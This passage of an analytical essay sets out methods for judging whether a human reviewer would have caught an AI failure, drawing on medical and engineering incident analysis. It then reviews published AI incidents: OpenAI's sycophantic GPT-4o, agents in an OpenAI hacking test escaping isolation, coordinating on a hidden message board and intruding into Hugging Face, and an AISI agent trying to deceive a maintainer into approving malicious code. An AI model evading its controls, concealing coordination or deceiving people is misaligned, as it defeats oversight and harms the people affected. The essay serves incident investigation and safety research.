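The method needs records that few companies keep. Each message between agents has to be signed and list the earlier messages it responds to. An exact replay also needs fixed model versions and a controlled computing setup. If the model runs on another company's servers, Audita can only repeat the replay many times and estimate how much the risk falls. It also can't account for influences outside the recorded messages, such as a colleague's spoken remark.

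Audita can show that a refusal would have saved the folder, but even with perfect records, it could not show how likely the engineer was to catch the error and refuse.

### Putting a person into the replay

An investigator needs both figures to answer the full question. Suppose the company restarts the session 20 times from the point where the deletion is refused. In 18 of them the agent finds a safe way to clean up, and in the other two it deletes the folder with a different command that gets approved. A refusal would have saved the folder about 90% of the time. If the engineer had a 22% chance of refusing, as in the earlier example, her chance of preventing the loss was about 20%.

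The company could measure the chance of a refusal by putting real people into the replay. It would need to restore what the engineer would have seen on her screen as well as the state of her files. Unlike a language model, a person can't start again with no memory of the last attempt, so the company would have to use a different engineer for each replay. The result would therefore describe an average colleague rather than the one on duty. If 10 of 50 engineers stopped the deletion, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 33%.

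Those engineers should work through the whole session, so that the deletion is the sixtieth request they see. But if someone refuses the twelfth request, the agent may act differently afterward and never ask to delete the folder. The company should let the session continue and record whether the folder survives, since a person might have prevented the loss by objecting early. Some of the sessions should be harmless decoys.

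Driving researchers could do something similar with a driving simulator. Volunteers would drive the Santa Monica route at their own chosen speed, starting before the turn onto the street where the collision happened. They might still drive differently from usual, because they would know that no child could be hurt.

A simulated engineer would be cheaper than 50 real ones, and a company could build one in roughly the way Waymo built NIEON. Waymo fitted NIEON's response times and braking to records of what people did in emergencies. The company would need similar records of people approving and refusing requests, including plenty of harmful requests, and would then have to test the simulation on cases that weren't used to build it.

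Ordinary requests would be almost useless for that test, because users approve nearly all of them, so a program that always predicted approval would look accurate. The company should show errors that its AI reviewer missed to both real engineers and the simulated one, and compare their verdicts case by case. It should also check that the simulated engineer catches fewer errors late in a long session, as Anthropic's testers did.

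Simply asking a language model to act as a tired engineer would be a poor substitute. AI systems tend to miss the same errors, so the model might approve the deletion for the same reason the AI reviewer did. The investigator would then record a failure shared by two AI systems and learn nothing about people.

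## Root-cause investigation in medicine and engineering

After an accident, hospitals and nuclear plants usually rely on a structured investigation, in which a team gathers records, interviews the people involved and decides what to change. Few companies could rerun the incident with fifty different engineers instead. Investigation methods differ in how they assess whether a person would have prevented the event, and some leave it out.

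To compare the methods, suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis registers at a new clinic. Her old records list 10 mg of methotrexate but not how often she takes it, and the label on her pill bottle reads "daily". People with this disease normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Her new doctor copies the label into the order. The pharmacy has replaced its pharmacist's check with an AI reviewer, which approves the order. Two weeks later she is in hospital with a dangerously low blood count. The records and the bottle come from a case in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model recommended the refill to a doctor. The AI reviewer and the injury are invented.

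### Causes behind the error

Hospitals usually investigate serious events with root cause analysis (RCA). A team reconstructs what happened, looks for the conditions that led to it and recommends changes. The results have been mixed. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) reports that the same events have recurred in hospitals that had already analysed them. It proposes a revised method, also called RCA2 ("RCA squared"), that puts more emphasis on action.

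An RCA2 team has four to six members, who should start within 72 hours and finish within 30 to 45 days. They interview the staff involved in the event, but those staff can't join the team. The team draws up a timeline, compares it with what should have happened and looks for the reason behind each difference.

The team has to explain what led to any human error it finds. The foundation argues that if one well-trained person makes a mistake in their normal working environment, something in that environment made the mistake easier, and colleagues could make it too. "The resident selected the wrong dose" is therefore not an acceptable finding on its own. The team would have to add, for example, that the ordering screen shows the doses too close together.

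In the methotrexate case, an RCA2 team might find that the old records left out the frequency and that the AI reviewer had no fixed rule for this drug, which made a daily order more likely to get through. The team wouldn't have to ask whether a pharmacist would have stopped it. If a pharmacist had approved the order, the team would assume that other pharmacists could have done the same. That is reasonable for people with the same training, although nobody tests it. It is less reasonable when the reviewer is an AI, because an AI's mistake is only weak evidence that a pharmacist would have made it too.

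RCA2 teams can often choose a repair without settling the question. They rank repairs with an action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted from workplace safety in 2001. Repairs rank higher if they depend less on people remembering to do something correctly:

| Strength | Example from RCA2 | Equivalent for the methotrexate order |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | One person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation | A pharmacist looks over the orders that the AI reviewer approved |
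| Intermediate | Two nurses calculate the dose independently | A pharmacist judges each order before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict |
| Stronger | Tubing that connects only the correct way | The ordering system refuses daily methotrexate for arthritis |

A system that blocks the order would have prevented the injury no matter who was reviewing, so the clinic could install it without knowing what a pharmacist would have done. But it would stop only one known error. The clinic still needs to know how often pharmacists catch what the AI reviewer misses before it can decide who should check future orders for mistakes that no rule covers.

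The foundation also wants hospitals to measure whether each repair works. In its invented example, an MRI scanner's magnet pulls in a patient's oxygen cylinder, and the hospital decides to install metal detectors at the doors. Staff will carry five metal objects past each detector and expect an alarm every time. The clinic could test a retrained AI reviewer similarly, with planted methotrexate orders, but five would be far too few because a reviewer that caught all five might still miss up to about half of all such orders.

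Investigators who use the London Protocol, a British method first published in 2004, go through a patient's care in order and look for care delivery problems. *The London Protocol* describes these as care that went beyond safe limits and had a direct or indirect effect on the outcome. For each problem, the investigator notes the patient's condition at the time and then looks for contributory factors, such as workload or poor communication. The copied label and the AI reviewer's approval would probably both count as care delivery problems. To decide this, the investigator must judge what safe care would have been and whether it would have changed the outcome, but not whether a pharmacist would have provided it.

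*Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents*, in its 2024 edition by Vincent, Adams and colleagues, describes incident analysis as "a window on the system" and gives more attention to care that went well. Successes can be very useful in answering the question about the pharmacist. If the clinic kept notes of the daily methotrexate orders that its pharmacists used to query, those notes would serve the same purpose as the engineer's approval history.

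### The substitution test

The substitution test is the closest method to judging whether a human would have caught the error. The psychologist James Reason popularised it and credited it to Neil Johnston. An investigator imagines replacing the person who made the mistake with a colleague of similar training and experience, who faces the same situation and knows only what that person knew. If the colleague would probably have done the same, there is little point in blaming the individual, and the investigator should look for a problem in the system.

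For the methotrexate order, the test replaces the AI reviewer with a pharmacist to see whether the pharmacist would have failed too. This reference reviewer should have ordinary training, the usual few seconds per order, and a record that doesn't state the dosing frequency.

Treating a comparable AI system as the equivalent of a colleague would excuse almost any miss, because AI systems tend to miss the same errors.

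Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have made a similar mistake. This question is a good way to restrain blame, but it makes mistakes very easy to excuse. A pharmacist who would stop nine in ten of these orders would still have to answer no, because they couldn't be sure of stopping this one. If the clinic took that answer to mean that pharmacists would have failed too, it would excuse the AI reviewer for an error that pharmacists nearly always catch.

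Investigators usually run the substitution test in their heads after learning the outcome, and hindsight probably makes the imagined colleague too careful. The clinic could instead run it as a blind review by 20 pharmacists.

### How well physicians agree about preventability

An investigator who has no real colleagues to test might ask an experienced doctor whether someone could have prevented the harm. Researchers have collected many such judgements about hospital deaths, and the doctors often disagree.

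Reviewers agree more about what happened than about whether it was preventable. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, members of a hospital committee reviewed the records of patients who had died, and then the committee reviewed them again. The two reviews agreed well on whether the patient had suffered an adverse event (an injury caused by care), but only fairly well on whether it was preventable. Reviewers also agreed on the suspected cause in 78% of cases, but this result is very uncertain because there were only nine cases.

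Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) combined 23 studies in which clinicians judged case notes, and report how far two reviewers agreed beyond chance, again as κ. When reviewers judged how preventable a death was, κ for a single review ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. They calculate that with a κ of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of the same case before it could rely on the result for a high-stakes decision, such as imposing sanctions.

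Those numbers fit a standard formula for how reliability grows when several reviewers' judgements are averaged. If r is the reliability of one review, then

reliability of n reviews = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.35, eight reviews give a reliability of 0.81 and 17 give 0.90. The number needed rises quickly when single reviews are less reliable:

| Reliability of one review | Reviews needed to reach 0.8 | Reviews needed to reach 0.9 |
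|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.14 | 25 | 56 |
| 0.10 | 36 | 81 |

The reliability of 0.14 comes from *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, in which 13 physicians rated how preventable 480 deaths were on a scale from 0 to 100, with four physicians rating each death. A statistical model put 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group, but even for these, any one physician had a 50% chance of giving a rating of 25 or less. The reliability is low partly because four-fifths of the ratings were zero, and it is hard to measure whether reviewers can tell cases apart when they rate most of them the same.

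In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001), physicians reviewed deaths at US veterans' hospitals and estimated that about 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive with the best possible care. A critic writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suspected that some of the reviewers wanted to show that things were not as bad as people said. He also pointed out that their 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in an earlier study. Similar overall rates don't show that reviewers agree about individual deaths, because two panels could both call 6% of deaths preventable without choosing any of the same ones.

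Hayward and Hofer's estimate fell to 0.5% when they adjusted for variation in the reviewers' ratings and counted only patients who would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health. A verdict of "preventable" therefore depends heavily on which outcome had to be prevented. For the methotrexate order, the investigator should specify whether the pharmacist had to stop the order or only keep the patient out of hospital, for example by phoning her a week later.

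Training and structure may help reviewers agree. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 experienced doctors had a day of training, written guidance and a structured form. To reduce false positives, they also discussed with an expert every death that seemed at all avoidable. But discussing only those deaths can't catch avoidable ones that a reviewer missed, so a procedure like this would tend to lower the number of deaths judged avoidable.

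Adding reviewers doesn't remove a hindsight bias that they all share. The doctors in these studies were also judging what good care would have achieved, while the investigator wants to know what an ordinary pharmacist would have done. The investigator's question may be easier because it is about a single decision, but the studies didn't test it.

### Layers of defence and checks that fail together

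Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of an accident in engineering. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes made at the time of the accident, such as copying the wrong label. Others are conditions that existed long before, such as understaffing or a record system that accepts a drug order without a dosing frequency.

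In the Swiss cheese model, the clinic replaced one slice, the pharmacist, with another that has holes in different places. The investigator has to judge whether the pharmacist would have stopped the methotrexate order. The model is a useful reminder to check the other slices too, but it doesn't provide probabilities, and it can mislead people into treating the holes as independent.

Engineers who study human reliability have tried to put numbers on this. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, comes from a handbook for nuclear power plants. Its formulas give the chance that someone fails at a task when the task before it has already failed. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define five levels of dependence between the two. If p is the chance of failing when nothing else has gone wrong,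 and p is 0.1, the results are:

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second check fails | Chance that it catches the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10 | 90% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.145 | 85.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.229 | 77.1% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0% |

At low dependence, for example, the calculation is (1 + 1.9)/20 = 0.145. If the first failure is the AI reviewer's miss and the second is the pharmacist's, the last column is the rate at which the pharmacist catches errors the AI missed.

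Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of a single one. With d as the degree of dependence,

chance of failure = d + (1 − d)p

where d is 0 at zero dependence, 5% at low, 14.3% at moderate, 50% at high and 100% at complete. The conditional catch rate is then (1 − d)(1 − p), so high dependence simply halves the person's usual catch rate.

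The hard part is choosing the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a man checking his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures again in the same order, dependence is high, because he may misread the same digit. If he adds from the bottom up, dependence is low, and if he waits a day and starts over, it is zero for the arithmetic. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he will probably repeat the mistake, so dependence for that error is high or complete even a day later. Dependence is also complete when he gives an accounting firm a false but believable record of his expenses, because the firm has no way to detect the error.

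The methotrexate order looks more like the ambiguous instruction than the arithmetic. If the AI reviewer approved it because the bottle was labeled "daily", a pharmacist reading the same label might also believe it. But pharmacists learn to be wary of daily methotrexate, which would reduce the dependence. An investigator could defend any level of dependence from low to high, so the pharmacist's chance of catching the error could be anywhere from 45% to 85.5%.

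When analysts are unsure, Swain and Guttmann tell them to choose the higher level. This makes sense for a nuclear plant, where it is safer to assume that backups will fail. But after an AI failure, choosing the higher level lowers the pharmacist's estimated chance of catching the error, which makes the AI reviewer look better.

The value of p depends on the kind of check. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone doing a routine check misses 10% of errors with a written procedure and 20% without one. For a special, one-off check, they estimate 5%. These figures come partly from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and partly from their own experience in weapons production. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. People clicking through approval prompts do far worse, judging by Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% of the planted commands.

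Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between successive checkers and give credit for at most two of them on a routine task. They cite an experiment in an electronics plant in which the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the second found another 15%. The second inspection therefore caught 27% of the defects the first had missed, which gives a dependence, d, of about 39%.

The same calculation works for the studies in which people and AI judged the same cases:

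| Study | People's catch rate on all errors | Their catch rate on the AI's misses | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | 13.6% | 5.2% | 62% |
| Second breast cancers | 53.5% | 20.8% | 61% |
| Swiss interval cancers | 31.1% | 20.2% | 35% |

THERP's 50% for high dependence, which engineers chose by judgement more than 40 years ago, falls in the middle of these figures, so an investigator with no data could reasonably start there. In these studies, however, people didn't know what the AI had concluded, so the dependence came from cases that were hard for both. Swain and Guttmann were also concerned that a checker who believes earlier work is reliable will often miss even a clearly visible error. A pharmacist who checks orders after the AI reviewer could be affected by both shared difficulty and this expectation, while one who replaces the AI would face only the shared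 difficulty.

Yang and Park point out that THERP's values for d never had a documented basis, although engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated new values from student operators starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, d ranged from about 20% to 100%, so every estimate was above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials, in which the two actions failed together just once or twice. All eight pairs had failed together at least once, and a pair that never did would have had an estimate of zero. The students were also doing successive steps of their own work, not checking someone else's.

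The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has developed a newer model in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation for whoever acts next. In the clinic, for example, the AI reviewer's approval might move the order into a queue that pharmacists skim. That is a more concrete reason to expect them to miss the error than a label of "high dependence".

### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that explaining accidents as chains of failures is too narrow, because harm can occur even when every part works as designed. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a problem of control. People and machines act as controllers that keep a process within limits, and each relies on a process model, its picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when the controls are inadequate, often because a controller's process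 model is wrong.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for investigating accidents with this model. Investigators gather the basic facts, map the controllers and the information that passes between them, and work out why each controller's action seemed right at the time. They then look for weaknesses in the system as a whole and plan improvements.

For the methotrexate order, the limit is that no arthritis patient should take the drug every day. The doctor, the AI reviewer, the pharmacy's manager and the company that supplied the software all help enforce it. The AI reviewer treated "daily" as the patient's established dose because the bottle was the only source that gave a frequency. A CAST investigator would look at what the pharmacist used to do when a record was incomplete. Perhaps she phoned the previous clinic. If the AI reviewer can only approve or block an order,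 nobody took over that part of her job when the pharmacy started using the software.

This is useful evidence about whether a human would have caught the error, because it identifies information and options that a person would have had and the AI reviewer lacked. It also suggests that letting the AI reviewer hold an order and request the missing frequency would be a better fix than retraining. But CAST has no step for estimating how likely the pharmacist was to phone about the order on a busy afternoon.

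Much of the published support for CAST comes from case studies in which analysts apply it to a known accident and find factors that the original investigation left out. These case studies are good evidence that CAST produces longer and perhaps better lists of causes, but weak evidence that hospitals or companies that use it have fewer accidents.

### Dekker's objection

Some safety researchers would reject the question about the pharmacist. In *They Should Have …*, a chapter of *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Sidney Dekker warns investigators against phrases such as "they could have" and "if only they had". Hindsight makes it easy to see what would have prevented an accident, but Dekker says it is an illusion to think that this explains the accident.

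He is right about explanation. Saying that the doctor should have phoned the old clinic describes something that didn't happen, and doesn't explain why copying the label seemed reasonable to someone with the bottle in front of her and other patients waiting. Similarly, "a pharmacist would have caught it" doesn't explain why the AI reviewer approved the order. To explain that, an investigator needs to know what information the reviewer received and how it handled the missing frequency.

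But the clinic also has to choose a repair, which requires a counterfactual. If it recommends bringing back the pharmacist, it is predicting that fewer wrong doses would reach patients with her there. Even methods designed to avoid blame rely on such claims. The finding in the foundation's MRI example is that the lack of a metal detector made the accident more likely, which, like "they should have checked", is a claim about something that didn't happen.

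Dekker's objection is most persuasive when someone who knows the outcome makes claims about what people should have done. It is less persuasive against a prediction of what a pharmacist would have done, if the investigator specifies what she would have seen and how much time she would have had. To predict this well, the investigator has to understand why people at the clinic work as they do, which is what Dekker wants investigators to study.

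### Morbidity and mortality reviews for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss complications and deaths to learn from them. In September 2026, Mui and colleagues proposed a version for AI failures in health care. A hospital would preserve the evidence, reconstruct each case and assign someone to carry out the resulting changes. Reviewers would look for where the risk entered and how it spread, rather than choose between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician.

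They would then classify each case in four parts. For the methotrexate refill, the classification is roughly:

| Part | Methotrexate refill |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The medication history was incomplete and the bottle said "daily" |
| Mechanism | The AI trusted a wrong outside source and did not recognise a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | It recommended a dose that could have caused severe harm if the doctor had accepted it |
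| Corrective action | A fixed check on methotrexate frequency, a step to verify the medication history, pharmacist review of high-risk refills and monitoring of similar cases |

Two clinicians applied this classification to five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 parts. This is weak evidence that it will work in practice. The clinicians' initials match those of two of the proposal's four authors, who presumably knew what each category meant. The cases were also clear-cut medication errors, which made the test easy. Reviewers of hospital deaths likewise agreed fairly well about what had gone wrong but much less about preventability. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the method prospectively and that its reliability needs testing with other reviewers and at other institutions.

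The proposed forms have no field for whether a person would have caught the error. The nearest field records whether existing monitoring should have detected it. Yet in four of the five cases, the corrective actions include sending some cases to a pharmacist or another clinician, which helps only if that person notices what the AI missed. That seems likely for a pharmacist who sees methotrexate prescribed daily, but a hospital that used the forms as they stand would collect no evidence on whether reviewers catch such errors.

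The forms would, however, preserve most of what a hospital needs to find out whether a human reviewer would have caught the failure. They record the AI's exact input and output, the user's role and, where possible, the software version. The hospital could then show the same case to pharmacists who haven't heard about it. Mui and colleagues expect some of this information to be missing, especially when an outside company controls the software. They would still complete the review and record the gap as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness for the hospital to fix.

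Some of the cases a hospital collects, like some of Anthropic's 52 real cases, would be there only because a person caught them, so the hospital should be careful about counting catches. Mui and colleagues warn that staff are more likely to report a near miss when they recognise that AI was involved. A pharmacist who approves a wrong dose may never learn there was anything to report.

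## What published reports of AI incidents show

Published accounts of real AI failures have an advantage over experiments because the errors and the pressures on people were real. They can also answer part of the question without guesses about what a reviewer would have done. In each of the five incidents below, people had at least one chance to stop the error, and we know something about how they responded.

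The right fix depends partly on whether anyone noticed the problem and what happened to their warning. If nobody noticed, reviewers need better information or tools. If somebody noticed but the warning never reached the decision-maker, the organisation needs to improve how it passes warnings on. If the decision-maker heard the warning and went ahead anyway, adding reviewers may not help, because their warnings may be overruled too.

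### A vague warning, overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Its responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching an update to its model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some of these testers worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt"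 slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on those remarks alone, but decided to launch it.

The testers noticed something without recognising what it was, and the people who could have stopped the launch didn't. By the definition of a catch, nobody caught the error. Under OpenAI's arrangement at the time, both people and automated evaluations failed to catch it.

OpenAI wrote that, looking back, the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". That may be right, but checking it requires knowing how often the same testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the testers had found something slightly off in all of them, their unease about this one carried little information, and giving them a veto would have blocked every update. If they had complained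 only about this one, overruling them was a serious mistake. OpenAI didn't publish a count, so its account has the same gap as a blind review without decoys, which can't show how often reviewers object to something harmless.

The choice of reference reviewer matters here too. The users in the A/B test were also judging the model, and they approved of it, so anyone who thinks a human would have caught the sycophancy must mean the expert testers.

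After overruling its testers' warning, OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a launch in future, even when the metrics look good. This is sensible if the testers are right often enough. OpenAI could find out with little effort by asking each tester to write down, before every launch, whether they would block it and why.

### A fault that everybody passed

The clearest shared failure among the five was a bug in Claude Code. In spring 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about the product's quality to three separate changes, described in its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One change, made on 26 March, was meant to save users money by deleting the model's older reasoning once when they returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, a bug made the software delete older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive,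 and made odd tool choices.

The change had passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff without raising a warning. Human reviewers looked at it and let it through, so there is no need to guess what a human reviewer would have done.

The people involved didn't all have the same chance of catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions, so staff who used the product could easily have seen nothing wrong. The code reviewers were looking at the faulty code, but the bug arose from how three parts of the system interacted, and they may not have had all the relevant code open.

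Anthropic then reran its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes. When given all the code needed for complete context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug was, and a later find by a stronger AI is weak evidence that the human reviewers should have seen the bug. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each model made or how many false alarms there were.

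Anthropic does not describe a blind human review of the same changes. We know that a newer model with more context can improve AI review, but without a human comparison we don't know whether more context would help human reviewers. Anthropic's decision to let its AI reviewer see more of the surrounding code makes sense either way.

In one of the other two changes, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the amount of reasoning that Claude Code does by default. Its own tests had found slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and it accepted that trade until users' complaints persuaded it to reverse the decision on 7 April. Because Anthropic already knew the results would be slightly worse, it makes little sense to ask whether a reviewer would have caught the problem.

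On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, the company ran broader evaluations, and one that nobody had run before showed a 3% drop. Someone trying the model for an afternoon could hardly have noticed a difference that small, so a human reviewer with the same evidence would probably have approved the instruction too.

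Users eventually reported the problem, but even their reports were not a clear warning at first. Anthropic began investigating in early March and had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback.

### Warnings that never reached the decision

A warning from the person who notices something can also fail to reach the person who decides. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

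According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw early signs in late May, when an agent used an unauthorised communication channel and some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests resumed. But the leaders responsible for that response didn't know that the agents had built themselves a message board, or how significant their communication was. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. An alert from OpenAI's own monitoring led the company to discover the intrusion on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

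One group of people noticed part of the problem, and another group made the decision without understanding it. The leaders would plausibly have kept the tests switched off if they had known what the first team had seen, but this is a prediction. OpenAI writes that the broader implications were not yet understood, and a note about one agent's odd behaviour might have looked minor during an outage. Researchers could test the prediction by giving security managers a disguised version of the case, with the May observations in only half of the files, and asking whether they would resume the tests.

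Some of what OpenAI found later does not show what people could have noticed at the time. OpenAI searched its training and test records with AI monitors that it had improved, using hindsight, to find the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitors it had in May might have flagged much less.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers work on its premises over a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe that work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the third works for the research organisation Redwood Research. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether an omission was harmless or damaging. But the researchers set out to understand the agents,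 so the public still depends largely on OpenAI to learn what its staff saw and decided.

According to The Decoder, METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with the agents' underlying "motives" among the central questions. With little extra work, investigators could use the same interviews to ask which employees saw what, and when.

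A much deadlier case seems to have involved a similar breakdown. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an inquiry into a February 2026 missile strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children. The investigators' two central findings were that the military missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its computer systems didn't share information. A person had recognised that the target was a school, but the strike went ahead. The US military was using AI on a large scale to select targets in that war, but neither finding establishes what part AI played in this strike, so it would be premature to call the strike an AI failure.

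### Errors that people stopped

In two of the five incidents, a person stopped the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the first for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

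*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this false answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

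People therefore missed the error at first and caught it later. The analyst passed it on, and so did whoever began planning on the basis of the report. Whether a human caught it depends on whether the reference reviewer is the analyst or the officials who checked at the end. Much of the difference may be due to the material each had. The officials went back to the underlying intelligence, while earlier readers had a finished document. Schuler notes that its familiar format apparently made it look like any other intelligence report. The coding agent's note about a temporary folder could have reassured the engineer in much the same way.

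We don't know why the officials looked. The military would probably stop the next such error if somebody always checks the source before a boarding, but it might not if one officer just happened to feel suspicious that day. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the officials looked more closely only shortly before the planned operation, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Without knowing which chatbot it was, an investigator could not rerun the query.

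The evidence for this is thin. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had no immediate comment. The sources agree that people caught the error in time, but it isn't safe to conclude much more than that.

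The second catch is much better documented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and tried to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

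The catch is impressive because the agent was actively trying to prevent it. But a single success is compatible with almost any catch rate, since the 95% confidence interval for one out of one runs from 2.5% to 100%. The interval also doesn't account for the case being reported because it was remarkable. AISI cautions that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

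The maintainer was also judging code from strangers, which maintainers have good reason to distrust, whereas the engineer was answering a request from an agent she had put to work herself. No AI reviewer had already cleared the code, and AISI had deliberately switched off the AI developers' own safety filters for the test, so the maintainer's refusal can't count towards a conditional catch rate.

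AISI's own staff had little chance to act early because they had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and a general security alert drew attention to them on 28 July. Staff then started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI believes that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The quick response supports this, because it suggests that staff were ready to act and lacked only a warning.

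### What a record has to contain

In most of these cases, the published facts are not enough to judge whether a human reviewer would have caught the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to explain an agent's failure. They need activity logs that record each component's inputs and outputs with timestamps. They also need the system's exact versions and settings, without which nobody can reconstruct the incident, and details of the tools the agent used, including their state before and after use.

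In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant could have exposed confidential data. Researchers could use public information to list the likely causes, such as a failure to filter malicious instructions. To confirm any of them, they would have needed the logs, the model's reasoning and a history of changes to Copilot's defences, none of which was public.

Their list is about the agent, so it has no entry for what a human reviewer saw. An investigator who wants to know whether a person would have caught the error needs some further items. For the deleted folder, the first four rows below follow Ezell and colleagues, and the last three are additions:

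| What to keep | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The session log, with the AI reviewer's input and verdict | Whether the AI reviewer had enough information to find the error |
| Versions and settings of the agent and the AI reviewer | Whether the company can rerun the request |
| The value of `$HOME` at each step | Which folder the command was going to delete |
| The time of every request and verdict | How many requests came before this one, and whether a refusal would have arrived in time |
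| The prompt as the engineer would have seen it | Whether she could have worked out which folder was at risk |
| The approval rules in force that day | Whether the request would have reached her at all |
| Her recent approvals and refusals, with any reasons | How readily she refuses requests like this one |

The prompt is the easiest of these to lose. When an AI reviewer takes over, the prompt never appears on anyone's screen, so no copy exists unless the company has its software produce one. The company can't count on recreating the prompt later, because a newer version of the software may lay it out differently.

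If a person reviewed the case, the record should quote what they said before the outcome was known. OpenAI reported that some testers found GPT-4o "slightly off", but that could describe anything from a passing impression to a firm objection. A dated note from each tester would have shown which it was.

Companies also delete records after a time. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Thirty days of records would have covered Anthropic's caching bug, which lasted 15 days, but not the roughly eight weeks between the first signs that OpenAI's team saw and the alert in July. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent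 does riskier work, such as handling money, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. They also suggest publishing redacted logs and giving the complete ones only to investigators, since a full session can contain private data.

### Reporting duties

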